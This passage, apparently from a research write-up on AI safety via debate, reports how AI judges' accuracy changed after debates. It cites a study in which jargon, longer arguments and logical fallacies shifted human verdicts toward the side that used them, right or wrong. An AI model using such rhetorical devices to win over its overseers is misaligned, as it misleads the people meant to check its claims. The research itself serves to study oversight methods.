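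Results from AI judges that were mostly right before the debates hint at what might happen on settled questions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates, a change that was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068). GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.044). So a judge that starts out mostly right can lose accuracy, as the calculation with fixed switching rates would predict, but it does not always do so.

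A debater's style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon, longer arguments and logical fallacies together shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.
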